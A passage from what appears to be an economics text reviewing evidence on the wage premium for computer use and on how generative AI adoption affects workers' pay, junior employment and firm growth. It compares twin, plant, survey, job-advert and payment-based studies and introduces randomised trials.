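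The German test is probably the better one, because many of Bell's future managers and professionals had only just started work at 23, and their pay could not yet show much of what would later set them apart. Even so, the German test is an imperfect placebo, since workers who already know how to use a computer might earn more for that skill before their employer installs one. A significant coefficient also shows only that selection exists, not that it accounts for the whole premium, so the estimates that follow workers over time matter as well.

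### Twins

Identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so comparing them removes many of the differences in ability and family background that surveys miss, without requiring past data on each person. Krashinsky (2004), in *Do Marital Status and Computer Usage Really Change the Wage Structure?*, used data on identical twins collected at a twins festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, alongside two general surveys of American workers. In ordinary regressions, according to his working paper, using a computer appeared to raise earnings by as much as two extra years of schooling, but in comparisons between twins it was not an important cause of earnings.

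Misreported computer use biases a comparison of twins more than an ordinary survey. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs only one twin uses a computer, and that one answer in twenty is wrong. About 8 of the other 80 pairs will wrongly appear to differ, and about 2 of the 20 will wrongly appear alike. Only 18 of the 26 apparent differences are then real, so if the true effect is 10%, the estimate will be about 7%. In a simple comparison of users with non-users, the same errors would lower the estimate only to about 9%. Krashinsky adjusted for measurement error and still found that computer use had little effect on wages.

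Twins can also differ in ways that affect both pay and computer use, since something must have led one of them into a job with a computer. Such differences would normally raise the estimate, so they can't explain why Krashinsky found such a small premium. People who attend a twins festival may not resemble the whole workforce, but the general surveys supported the same conclusion.

### Plants and workplaces

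Differences between employers may also explain why computer users earn more. A profitable firm may both pay well and buy computers, so its staff would earn more even without the machines. Several economists in the 1990s therefore studied plants. Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske found in 1997 that American plants using more new technologies paid higher wages. According to the summary of their study in *Technological Change and Wages* (Bartel and Sicherman, 1999), these plants had employed better-paid workers even before they adopted the technologies.

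In a study of British plants described by DiNardo and Pischke, Lucy Chennells and John Van Reenen found that the link between advanced technology and skilled workers' pay grew from 0.053 to 0.135 when they compared firms with themselves over time. If selection were the main problem, removing fixed differences between firms should have shrunk the link. But firms tend to invest when they have cash, and profitable firms tend to pay more, so a good year can bring both new machines and higher wages. Chennells and Van Reenen found little effect of technology on pay when they used research spending and patents as instruments, but DiNardo and Pischke doubted this result too, because research spending could affect wages in other ways.

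A plant's average wage also changes when different people work there. *Technology Use and Worker Outcomes*, a US Census Bureau working paper from 2000, linked workers to their plants and followed each pairing over time. It found that adopting technology had no significant effect on the pay of highly skilled workers and lowered the pay of less skilled ones. As plants adopted more technologies, skilled workers became less likely to leave and unskilled workers became more likely to. The average wage at such a plant would rise even if none of its workers got a raise.

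Dostie, Jayaraman and Trepanier (2010), in *What (if any) are the returns to computer use?*, used North American data linking workers to their employers to correct for selection among both. They found that computer users earned almost 4% more than non-users. Without the correction, the estimate was more than twice as large. Their mixed-effects model usually treats the unmeasured traits of workers and workplaces as random draws unrelated to the measured ones. That is a strong assumption because abler workers may be more likely to get computers, and if it fails, some selection bias remains in the 4%. Using a Canadian survey, Dostie and Trépanier, in *Returns to computer use and organizational practices of the firm*, found that the size of the premium depended on how the firm organised its work, so there may be no single return to using a computer.

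The pattern has reappeared with robots. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed Dutch workers and firms from 2009 to 2020. Blue-collar workers doing routine jobs lost earnings and employment when their firms adopted robots, while workers whose jobs the robots didn't directly affect gained. About half of these effects came from differences between workers, because adopting firms hired people with higher earning potential even before adopting robots.

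### Pencils in 1998/99

Spitz-Oener's defence of the computer premium rests on the 1998/99 wave of the German survey. The table gives the coefficients from one regression that includes all the tools, so each coefficient is the pay gap for that tool among workers who use the other tools alike.

| Tool used at work | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 | 1998/99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.126 | 0.146 |
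| Calculator | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| Telephone | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.045 | −0.019 |
| Pen or pencil | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| Sitting down | 0.058 | 0.050 | – | 0.065 |

In 1979, the wage premium for using a computer was nearly the same as the premium for using a pencil. By 1998/99 the pencil premium had disappeared and the computer premium had more than doubled. But people who worked sitting down still earned over 6% more than people who didn't. Sitting was one of the original placebos, and because it doesn't itself raise pay, this gap indicates that selection was still present in the new data.

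Spitz-Oener also applied the same series of controls to each tool. The raw computer coefficient was 0.275. It fell to 0.182 with controls for personal characteristics, to 0.123 with controls for the tasks people did at work, and to 0.076 with controls for occupation. The pencil coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero once she controlled for tasks. She also matched each computer user with a non-user who had similar measured characteristics, which gave premiums of 6 to 8% within occupations. None of these methods controls for traits that the survey didn't measure. Even after one round of matching, 25% of the computer users had degrees, compared with 17% of their matches.

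Her estimates also suggest that computer users gained more from computers than non-users would have. Without controls for occupation, the average effect was 0.138 for users and 0.120 for the whole workforce. People seem to end up with computers partly because they stand to benefit from them.

### Inferring demand from pay and supply

Krueger himself moved on to a method that doesn't depend on who uses a computer. Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998), in *Computing Inequality*, treated the wages of college and high-school workers as prices. The growth in demand that reconciles graduates' numbers with their pay is

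D = S + σW

where S is the yearly growth in the supply of college-educated workers relative to others, W is the growth in their relative pay, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. With σ set at 1.4, and each figure roughly a percentage change per year, they found:

| Period | Relative pay | Relative supply | Implied demand |
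|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–50 | −1.86 | 2.35 | −0.25 |
| 1950–60 | 0.83 | 2.91 | 4.08 |
| 1960–70 | 0.69 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| 1970–80 | −0.74 | 4.99 | 3.95 |
| 1980–90 | 1.51 | 2.53 | 4.65 |
| 1990–96 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 2.97 |

The 1970s show why supply matters. Demand for graduates grew faster in that decade than in the 1960s, but their relative pay fell because so many more people had been to college.

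Demand for educated workers grew on average by about 2.5% a year from 1940 to 1970 and about 4% a year from 1970 to 1996. This apparent acceleration, at about the time computers spread, depends heavily on the 1940s, when pay gaps narrowed sharply. Without that decade, the earlier average is 3.8% and the acceleration nearly vanishes. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and put more weight on the shift towards educated workers within individual industries, which sped up from the 1960s to the 1970s and stayed fast afterwards.

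That shift was greatest in the industries that used computers most, which is the basis for the estimate that computers explain 30 to 50% of the extra demand. The abstract of the 1997 working paper puts "explain" in quotation marks when it gives that figure, and the published article says it is not clear whether a causal interpretation is appropriate.

The caution is justified, because industries select into computers as workers do. Bartel and Sicherman followed young Americans in manufacturing from 1979 to 1993 and compared industries on six measures of technological change, such as research spending and investment in computers. Wages were higher in industries where technology changed faster. When the analysis followed individuals as they moved between industries, pay still differed across industries, but the differences were no longer related to the rate of technological change. The more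 able workers had gone to the high-technology industries. This shows that comparing industries doesn't remove the selection problem. It doesn't overturn the result for industries as a whole, because Bartel and Sicherman could only study manufacturing and had no data on the technology each worker used.

### From users to tasks

A comparison of computer users with non-users misses how computers affect the pay of workers they replace, such as a bookkeeper whose job disappeared when the firm bought accounting software. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked instead which parts of a job a computer can do. As Spitz-Oener summarises their argument, computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning those that a programmer can write down as rules, and make people more productive in non-routine tasks that involve analysis or dealing with others.

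Spitz-Oener used the same idea to explain why the pencil premium vanished. The German survey asked workers which activities they performed, and she scored each worker on the percentage of activities they did in each category. Someone who did two of the four analytic activities scored 50. She then compared changes across occupations between 1979 and 1998/99. For each 10-percentage-point increase in computer use, an occupation's score for routine manual work fell by about 5.6 points and its score for interactive work rose by about 1.9. Occupations where pencil use grew shifted instead towards routine clerical work and away from dealing with people.

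In 1979 the typical users of both tools were office staff, technicians and sales clerks. Twenty years later, that was still true only of computer users. Since analytic and interactive work pays better, Spitz-Oener suggests that computer users earned their premium by moving into it, though she calls this explanation speculative. Her regressions can't show whether computers changed the work or were adopted more in occupations that were becoming more analytic.

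Selection is harder to rule out when the question is about tasks. Krueger could compare the pay of individual secretaries, and a twin study could check his result. A task-based account makes predictions about whole occupations, which also differ in other ways, such as their exposure to foreign competition. Researchers therefore have to rule out selection between occupations, where they have fewer comparisons to make.

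### The premium and the rise in inequality

By the mid-2000s, there was strong evidence against a large wage premium for using a computer. Studies of French, German and Canadian workers and of American twins all estimated a premium between about zero and 4% after accounting for selection. Simple comparisons had given estimates two to ten times as large. Bell's British study is the main exception, but it covers a decade when rising returns to skill would have inflated its estimates. None of these studies randomly assigned computers to workers, and economists later looked for something closer to random assignment in the spread of broadband and in subsidies for computers.

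Whether computers had increased inequality remained an open question, since they could widen pay gaps without raising an individual's pay for using one. The early timing of the rise in inequality was still evidence against it, and the estimates of computers' effect on output that DiNardo and Pischke report disagreed. If Krueger's whole premium had reflected higher output, computers would have added 0.38% a year to American output in the mid-1980s, while a standard growth-accounting estimate was 0.16 percentage points. A study of individual firms implied about one percentage point a year for a slightly later period, but the firms that bought computers may have been more productive anyway.

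Technology may raise inequality partly through selection. Using job advertisements, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) found that American firms that adopted information technology went on to demand more varied skills and offer higher pay to workers at every skill level. They estimate that this accounts for most of the sorting of skilled workers into high-paying firms, which has been central to the growth of inequality. A study of the wage premium has to remove this sorting to isolate the effect of using a computer on a worker's pay, but a study of inequality has to count it if computers caused it.

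## Comparing workers and firms that adopt AI with those that do not

Economists who followed computer users over time often had only two observations of each worker, years apart, and had to infer who was using a computer at the time of the first. Economists studying chatbots have better records. Statistics Denmark can send a survey to every Dane's digital mailbox and link the answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation going back to 2008. Humlum and Vestergaard used these records to compare the same chatbot users before and after ChatGPT's release. Other economists have compared whole firms, and their results conflict.

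### Danish chatbot users and their pay

In November and December 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 Danes in 11 occupations to answer a survey. They chose occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software developers, accountants, teachers, journalists and office clerks. About 25,000 people (22%) at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. The results could be distorted if keen chatbot users were more likely to reply. To check for this, the researchers randomly varied the incentive for taking part, and found that willingness to respond made little difference to the results.

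About 43% of the workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots. Among workers whose employer offered no encouragement, company chatbot or training, 41% had used a chatbot for work. The share was 76% among those who were encouraged but given neither a chatbot nor training, and 93% among those who had all three.

Measured characteristics of firms, such as age, size and productivity, explain only 1.3% of the variation in employers' encouragement of AI use within an occupation. Many similar employers therefore made different choices, which makes comparisons between them more credible. But no register records managers' enthusiasm for new tools, which might also affect how a workplace grows.

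To estimate the effect on pay, they used a difference-in-differences regression:

ln Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜXᵢ + βₜAᵢ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is worker i's earnings in month t, and Aᵢ is 1 if the worker has used a chatbot at work. αᵢ is the worker's fixed effect. Xᵢ contains occupation, age, sex and potential experience in 2022. Its coefficients λₜ vary by month, so young accountants' pay can follow a different path from older teachers' pay. βₜ is the earnings gap between users and non-users in month t, minus the gap in November 2022. Any pre-trend would appear as drift in βₜ before that date.

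The researchers estimated βₜ separately for users whose employers encouraged chatbot use and for other users, comparing both groups with non-users whose employers did not encourage it. Before ChatGPT, the two groups of users earned premiums of 9% and 4%, which had not changed noticeably by December 2024. The monthly estimates rule out an effect larger than 3%.

Users' pay had been rising slightly faster than non-users' since before ChatGPT, so the researchers also ran a version of the analysis that gives users their own time trend. This version rules out average effects above 2%, but the trend absorbs part of any effect that builds up slowly. The researchers acknowledge this for changes of occupation, where the monthly estimates reach about 4% and the version with the trend gives 1.3%. The 3% bound is therefore safer for pay.

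Each bound rules out a chatbot pay premium as large as the one Krueger estimated for computers, but a 1% rise in pay is well within both.

Averages could also hide gains among heavy users, so Humlum and Vestergaard repeated the analysis for people who used chatbots every day, people who had started by late 2023, and people who said the tools saved them more than an hour a day. They found no detectable change in earnings for any of these groups, for workers who had taken on new AI-related tasks, or for workers whose employers combined encouragement with a company chatbot and training. The result also held when they used only the variation in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, which depends less on a worker's own ambition.

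Rigid pay doesn't seem to explain the result either. Danish software developers and marketing staff have flexible, decentralised pay and report the largest benefits from chatbots, while collective agreements set teachers' pay. The estimates were close to zero for all three groups. But the margins of error are much wider for single occupations than for the whole sample, so the estimates could have missed moderate effects.

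Workers may overestimate the time they save, or employers may keep the gain. The survey can't separate these explanations, but 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings, which matches the records.

Selection also affects the benefits that users report. The researchers model people as adopting a chatbot if its benefit to them exceeds the cost of learning it. When an employer makes adoption easier, the extra users are people who gain less, so the average reported benefit should fall. Instead, it was higher where employers encouraged chatbots. Among users with no employer initiative, 70% said they saved time, and encouragement alone added about 9 percentage points. The researchers infer that encouragement makes chatbots more useful. Employers may also encourage chatbots where they were already more useful, although the pattern held after controlling for firm characteristics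 and workers' detailed tasks.

### Changes of occupation

AI users changed occupation more often than non-users. For each worker, Humlum and Vestergaard counted the hours worked in every earlier month in the occupation the worker held in December 2024. Between November 2022 and December 2024, these hours grew by about 4% of a full-time job more for users than for non-users, roughly equivalent to four extra users in every hundred moving into a new occupation. The shift was largest in IT support, appeared to some extent among office clerks, and was absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal training.

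The researchers suggest that chatbots may have helped people change jobs by supplying knowledge the new job required, or that people who had just changed jobs may have turned to chatbots because they had a lot to learn. They argue that the absence of a pre-trend counts against a third explanation, that restless people both change jobs and try new tools.

The flat pre-trend doesn't help to choose between the first two explanations. Workers who changed occupation in 2024 were still new to their occupation at the time of the survey, unlike those who changed in 2021. If newcomers use chatbots more, then chatbot users will have changed occupation more often in recent years than non-users, even if chatbots caused none of the changes.

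Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who changed occupation than for other Danes who had jobs at both dates. About 3 of those points came from moving into occupations that pay more on average. This comparison is much weaker than the one for pay because it doesn't compare these users with non-users who also changed occupation, and changing occupation often brings a raise anyway. Even if chatbots caused all 12 points, they would have raised the average user's earnings by only about 0.5%, because only four users in a hundred changed occupation.

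### Junior jobs at Danish workplaces

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the United States had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in several of the Danish occupations they studied, including software development, customer support and marketing. Unlike the American researchers, they could check whether the declines occurred at workplaces that had adopted chatbots.

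Total employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots stayed within 2% of the level predicted from the comparison with other workplaces. The share of staff aged 22 to 25 changed by less than a third of a percentage point relative to those workplaces. Existing employees worked the same hours as before, and hiring and departures didn't change noticeably.

The researchers use these bounds to calculate how much of the national decline adoption could explain. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the share of young workers in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 points from about 8%. If every workplace that encouraged AI use had seen the largest fall that the estimates allow, adoption would account for 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. That is nearly a quarter of the decline, though the best estimate is close to zero.

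This calculation assumes that nobody used chatbots in workplaces without encouragement, but 41% of workers had used one where the employer did nothing. Encouragement alone raised the figure to 76%, so the comparison captures the effect of about 35 extra users per hundred workers. If the effect on junior jobs is proportional to the share of staff who have used a chatbot, a bound of 0.33 points for 35 users per hundred implies about 0.94 points for 100. For the whole sample, of whom 60% had used one, the bound is about 0.57 points, which is nearly the entire decline. This is a worst case, not a likely value, but it shows that the Danish data rule out a substantial role for chatbots less firmly than the first calculation suggests.

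### Effects on Danes who did not use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the missing intercept, any effect that users and non-users share, was small in Denmark. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use fared like non-users elsewhere, which suggests that their colleagues' chatbot use had little effect on them. The 11 occupations studied accounted for a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in the economy, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

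This evidence has gaps. Total hours can hold steady while junior jobs fall, if older workers' hours rise. People can't easily tell whether their pay would have been higher without AI, and surveys of workers leave out people who were never hired.

They also use a model of competing firms to work out how large the missing effect could be:

d ln W₀ = −(1/ε) d ln Y₀ + [(η − ε)/(εη)] d ln Y

Here d ln means a proportional change. W₀ is what firms that don't encourage chatbots pay for a given amount of skill, Y₀ is their output, and Y is the output of the whole industry. The parameter ε measures how easily customers switch between firms in the industry, and η how easily they switch to other industries. The first term reflects that a firm producing more has to cut its price to sell the extra output, which lowers the value of its workers' labour. The second reflects the loss of customers to competitors.

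If chatbots haven't made users more productive and firms that encourage their use haven't grown, both output terms are zero and so is the effect on W₀. But the researchers infer productivity from pay, because in their model a worker who produces 3% more than before earns 3% more than an otherwise identical colleague. If employers keep the gain instead, output could have risen while relative pay stayed the same.

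Small productivity gains also matter. If output rose by 1% at every firm and η were 1, the formula would give a 1% fall in W₀ whatever the value of ε. The pay comparison could not detect a gain that small, or the loss to non-users that would come with it.

The Danish evidence has other limits. The records end in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so they cover chatbots that workers prompted themselves but not the more autonomous tools that firms have bought since. Most workers negotiate their pay once a year, so employers had only about two chances to adjust it. The survey also didn't record when each person started using a chatbot, so the analysis counts all users as treated from December 2022. For someone who started in mid-2024, this includes a year and a half of data from before chatbot use could have had any effect.

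### American firms that advertise for AI staff

No American register records which companies use AI, so researchers have to infer it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, inferred it from job adverts. Their data came from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles online professional profiles, and covered about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They searched for adverts that mentioned generative AI, then used a language model to identify the jobs that involved building AI into the firm's work. They counted any firm with at least one such advert as an adopter.

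By March 2025, 10,433 firms had adopted AI, about 3.7% of the total. They were roughly four times the average size and accounted for 16% of employment. Junior employment followed parallel paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. In the first quarter of 2023 it began to fall at adopters relative to other firms, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. The fall in junior jobs came mostly from slower hiring, not from dismissals.

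Hosseini and Lichtinger also used a triple difference, which measures the gap between the changes in junior and senior employment at each firm, then compares that gap between adopters and non-adopters. Suppose junior employment at adopters falls by 7% and senior employment grows by 3%, while neither changes at other firms. The triple difference is then −10%. A lost contract that reduced both groups by the same proportion would not affect the estimate. This design also showed a fall in junior employment, relative to senior employment, of roughly 9% after six quarters.

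Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm doesn't remove the effect of a shock that affects juniors more. When a firm freezes hiring for any reason, its junior staff shrink fastest, because most new recruits are junior and some existing juniors are promoted. So if firms that hired too many graduates in 2021 were also more likely to advertise later for AI staff, junior employment at AI adopters would fall relative to senior employment in 2023 even if AI had no effect.

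Hosseini and Lichtinger tested several such explanations. They controlled for anything that affected juniors across a whole industry, and the decline remained. Past interest-rate surprises had not hit adopters' juniors harder than other firms' juniors, which makes higher interest rates a less likely explanation. Within adopting firms, the decline was about 7% larger in occupations highly exposed to AI than in other occupations. After 2023, adopters' junior job adverts also became less likely to include tasks that AI can do, while their senior adverts did not change in the same way. These last two patterns are the best evidence that AI was involved, because a general hiring freeze would not obviously produce them.

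The timing is harder to explain. The decline in junior employment started within months of ChatGPT's release, but the adopters include firms that posted their first AI job advert much later. These firms had not yet hired the AI staff who could have replaced juniors in early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, but say they can't test this with their data.

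Another comparison aligned firms by the date of their first advert for AI staff, to get closer to the moment of adoption. Junior employment did not differ significantly in the eight quarters before the advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This supports a causal reading more strongly than the comparison by calendar date does. But firms choose when to advertise for AI staff, and may do so as part of a wider reorganisation that also reduces graduate recruitment.

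### American firms that pay for AI

Kharazian and colleagues identified AI adopters from payments to AI vendors recorded by Ramp, a company that processes corporate card payments and bills. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, which excludes a single employee's brief experiment. They then tracked each firm's workforce in the Revelio records, which Hosseini and Lichtinger also used, and found growth in junior jobs instead of a decline.

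One study divided adopters by monthly AI spending per employee in the first three months. The 1,664 firms in the top third averaged $33.67, and the other 3,969 averaged $2.78. Over the 24 months after adoption, heavy spenders' employment was 10.2% higher than if it had grown like the comparison group's, and their entry-level employment was 12.0% higher. Light spenders showed no significant change in either.

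The choice of comparison group makes a large difference. Employment at light spenders also appeared to grow, by 6.5%, when compared with firms that never bought AI. But it was already on a different path in all 11 of the pre-adoption months that Kharazian and colleagues tested, a clear pre-trend. In their preferred design, they instead compared adopters with firms in the same spending group that adopted later, using only the months before those firms adopted. Light spenders' estimated growth then dropped to −0.6%. Nearly all of the apparent effect at these firms, which employed most of the adopters' workers, was selection.

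For heavy spenders, changing the comparison group lowered the estimate only from 12.6% to 10.2%. Selection could still explain much of that 10.2%. Heavy spenders' employment differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months before adoption, whereas chance alone would produce a significant difference in about one month out of twenty. Adopters of either kind were also far more likely than other firms to have venture capital. A start-up that has just raised money tends to hire people and buy software at the same time. A similar start-up that raised money a year later, and so adopted AI a year later, would until then look like a firm without AI that isn't growing.

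Spending per employee could also reflect hiring plans. The researchers divided early AI spending by the number of staff before adoption, so a firm that bought licences for people it was about to recruit would appear to use AI more intensively. Employment at heavy spenders had risen by only about 2% after three months, so licences for new staff who had joined by then can't have moved many firms into the top group, but licences bought in advance for later hires might have.

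The estimated effect grew from 7% after six months to about 32% after eighteen. Kharazian and colleagues attribute this to firms learning to use AI, but a firm growing faster for other reasons would also pull further ahead each month. The growth was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies. A pattern confined to one sector is too narrow to support the researchers' conclusion that their results counter predictions of broad job loss from AI.

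Spending data also show firms cutting labour that doesn't appear in their headcounts. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), by Ryan Stevens, who also worked on the Ramp study, compares firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers with other firms around the release of ChatGPT. The firms that had relied on freelancers adopted AI faster and cut their freelance spending, adding about 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut. AI could have replaced freelancers at a thirtieth of the price. But firms picked for unusually high spending on freelancers will often spend less later anyway, as projects end, and the ratio includes that decline. A firm could also replace freelancers with AI and still add employees, so the result is compatible with growth in headcount.

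### European firms and their American counterparts

The European study by Aldasoro and colleagues uses the AI adoption rates of similar American firms as an instrument, instead of comparing firms over time. It finds 4% higher labour productivity and no fall in employment, but these results hold only if the American rates are related to European firms' performance through AI alone. Every European firm of a given kind gets the same predicted adoption, so any other advantage of that kind of firm, such as a surge in demand on both continents, counts as an effect of AI.

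Instrumental-variable estimates magnify such errors because they divide the difference in productivity by the difference in adoption. Suppose one kind of European firm is 10 percentage points more likely to use AI because its American counterparts do. If AI raised each adopter's productivity by 4%, average productivity would be 0.4% higher for this kind of firm. But if a shared boom in demand caused half of that 0.4% difference, the true effect would be 2% and the estimate would still be 4%. A larger difference in predicted adoption would make the estimate less sensitive to the boom, but the bias would remain as long as the boom was related to American adoption.

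A useful check would be to run the same regression on productivity growth from years before firms used AI. If American adoption rates in the 2020s predicted which European firms became more productive a decade earlier, the 4% would include an advantage that predates their use of AI. Even if adoption rates didn't predict earlier growth, the 4% could still reflect a newer shock, such as a change in demand after the pandemic, that favoured the same kinds of firms in America and Europe.

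The employment result does little to settle the dispute over junior staff, because a firm can keep the same number of employees while replacing graduates with experienced workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger found roughly this pattern among American firms that adopted AI.

### What executives report

Another way to avoid choosing a comparison group is to ask managers what effects AI has had. For a 2026 working paper, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Kharazian and colleagues report that about 69% of the firms used AI. According to Humlum and Vestergaard's summary, the executives saw little effect on employment or sales per worker.

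*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 734 executives, who described AI use that was widespread but mostly limited to subscriptions. On balance, they expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Executives at larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, while those at smaller companies were more likely to expect growth in technical jobs.

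Managers know why they made a hiring decision, which outside researchers cannot observe. But to report AI's effect, they must guess how many people they would have hired without it, as workers must guess how long a task would have taken without AI. Managers also have reasons to give a flattering answer. Blaming AI for job cuts may sound better to investors than blaming weak sales, and a manager who approved an AI budget may prefer to report gains. Employment forecasts are even weaker evidence, since they describe executives' plans, not what has happened.

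### Why the results conflict

The main results on employment are:

| How researchers detected adoption | Adopters | Comparison group | All jobs | Junior jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish survey of workers | Workplaces that encourage chatbots | Workplaces that do not | No change above 2% | No change above 0.33 points in their share of staff |
| American job adverts | 10,433 firms | Firms with no such adverts | Senior jobs kept growing faster | −9% after six quarters |
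| American payments to AI vendors | 1,664 heavy spenders | Later heavy spenders | +10.2% | +12.0% |
| American payments to AI vendors | 3,969 light spenders | Later light spenders | No significant change | No significant change |
| European survey of firms | Firms that use AI or big data analytics | Firms predicted to adopt less | No fall | Not estimated |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four difficulties in comparing firms that adopt AI with those that do not, and credit the list to *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026), a working paper by Chandar and Klein Teeselink. Firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms act before they adopt, and effects spread to other firms. These difficulties can account for much of the disagreement among studies, because they bias the results in different directions.

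The two American studies cover very different firms. The heavy spenders in the Ramp data had 27 employees on average and employed only about 5% of the workers at adopting firms. Firms that advertise for AI specialists are much larger than average. A small start-up that buys AI is often about to grow, which biases the estimated effect on employment upward. A large company that advertises for AI staff may be reorganising after a hiring boom, which would bias the estimate for junior jobs downward. The forecasts in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues show a similar split between large and small companies, so some of the difference between the studies' estimates may reflect real differences in how large and small companies use AI.

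Poor measurement of adoption also matters, because different methods produce very different rates. Job adverts identified 3.7% of American firms as adopters by March 2025, payments identified 26% of the firms in the Ramp sample, and a survey of American executives put the rate at about 78% in November 2025. In studies that rely on job adverts, firms that use AI without advertising for specialists are counted in the comparison group.

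How much this weakens the estimates depends on which rate of AI use is right. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. At that rate, about 15% of the comparison group in the job-advert study would be users. If AI affected them as much as it affected the identified adopters, the estimated fall in junior jobs would be about 15% too small. Under the same assumption, if 69% of firms used AI, the estimate would be only about a third of the true effect. Equal effects are unlikely, though, because a firm whose staff occasionally consult a chatbot has probably changed less than one that hires people to install AI.

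The same dilution could reconcile the Danish result with the 9% fall in America. The Danish bound of 0.33 points on a base of 8% is about 4% of junior jobs, so a 9% fall at workplaces that encourage chatbot use would have been clearly visible if it had shown up in full. But the Danish study compares workplaces where most people have used a chatbot with workplaces where about four in ten have. If only a third of the effect showed up in that comparison, a 9% fall would appear as 3%, which the Danish data can't exclude. The studies also differ in country, in which jobs they count as junior and in how they define adoption, so both results may be right for the firms they cover.

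Anticipation of AI could bias the estimates in either direction. It hides an effect if firms without AI also slow their hiring, and Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the Danish decline in junior jobs. The comparison group in the Ramp data is firms that plan to adopt next year. If they hold back hiring by 3% while they wait, firms that have already adopted appear to grow 3% faster even if AI has not affected their growth.

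None of these comparisons measures effects on other firms. The estimated growth at heavy spenders is about 4,500 jobs across 1,664 firms. The economy gained up to that many jobs if the new recruits had been unemployed, but none if they came from competitors. Kharazian and colleagues did not trace where the recruits came from, although the Revelio career histories record previous employers.

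## Randomised experiments with AI tools

The studies of adopting firms disagree partly because researchers had to find comparison groups among firms that had chosen differently. An experimenter can instead assign the AI tool by lottery, so that ambitious workers, fast-growing teams and people on the way to promotion have the same chance of getting it as everyone else. Apart from chance differences, average Y0, the outcome without the tool, is then equal in both groups, so selection bias is zero and the gap in their average outcomes is the causal effect.

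Chance differences between groups matter most in small trials, and the standard error indicates roughly how large they are likely to be. A harder problem is that most workplace trials randomise only who is offered a tool, not who uses it.

### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Suppose a firm offers an AI assistant to 500 of its 1,000 workers by lottery. Of the whole workforce, 50% will use AI only if the firm offers it, 10% will use it either way, paying for it themselves if they have to, and 40% won't use it. Anyone who uses AI completes two more tasks a week.

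| Type of worker | Share of each group | Weekly tasks, offered AI | Weekly tasks, not offered AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI either way | 10% | 32 | 32 |
| Uses AI only if offered it | 50% | 24 | 22 |
| Never uses AI | 40% | 18 | 18 |
| Average | | 22.4 | 21.4 |

The offer raised average output by one task a week. Economists call this the intention-to-treat effect, and it is what a manager should expect from buying licences and letting people decide whether to use them. The effect of using AI is the intention-to-treat effect divided by the difference in take-up. The offer raised the share of AI users from 10% to 60%, so the effect of use is 1 ÷ 0.5, or two tasks a week. This is the same calculation as in the regional software contracts example, with the lottery as the instrument.

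Comparing users with non-users within the group offered the tool would reintroduce selection, even though the firm ran its lottery perfectly. Users in that group complete 25.3 tasks and non-users 18, a gap more than three times the true effect.

Dividing the offer's effect on output by its effect on use gives the tool's effect only on people whose use depended on the offer, known as the local average treatment effect. Workers who never use the tool might gain less or more from it. The estimate is also valid only if the offer changes output solely by changing use, which fails if, for example, the licence comes with a training day that helps everyone who attends.

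The estimated effect of an AI tool can depend heavily on what counts as use. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers were chosen by lottery to receive Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft. Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. The offer of the assistant cut this by 1.3 hours, while the estimated reduction for people who used it in at least half of the weeks was 3.6 hours, or 31%.

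The 3.6-hour estimate assumes that Copilot saved no time for anyone who used it less often than the regular users. Over 90% of workers with a licence used it at least once, and if the occasional users saved any time, the estimate for regular users includes those savings and is too high. Counting everyone who tried Copilot as a user would give an estimate a little above 1.3 hours. The actual saving for regular users is probably between the two figures.

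### Writing and consulting

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a trial that Noy and Zhang ran in January and February 2023, using the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, grant writers and managers, and paid them to write things like press releases and delicate emails. Everyone did one task unaided. Before a second task, half signed up for ChatGPT and the others signed up for an unrelated editing program, so that signing up took both groups similar effort. Experienced professionals graded the work without knowing who had written it.

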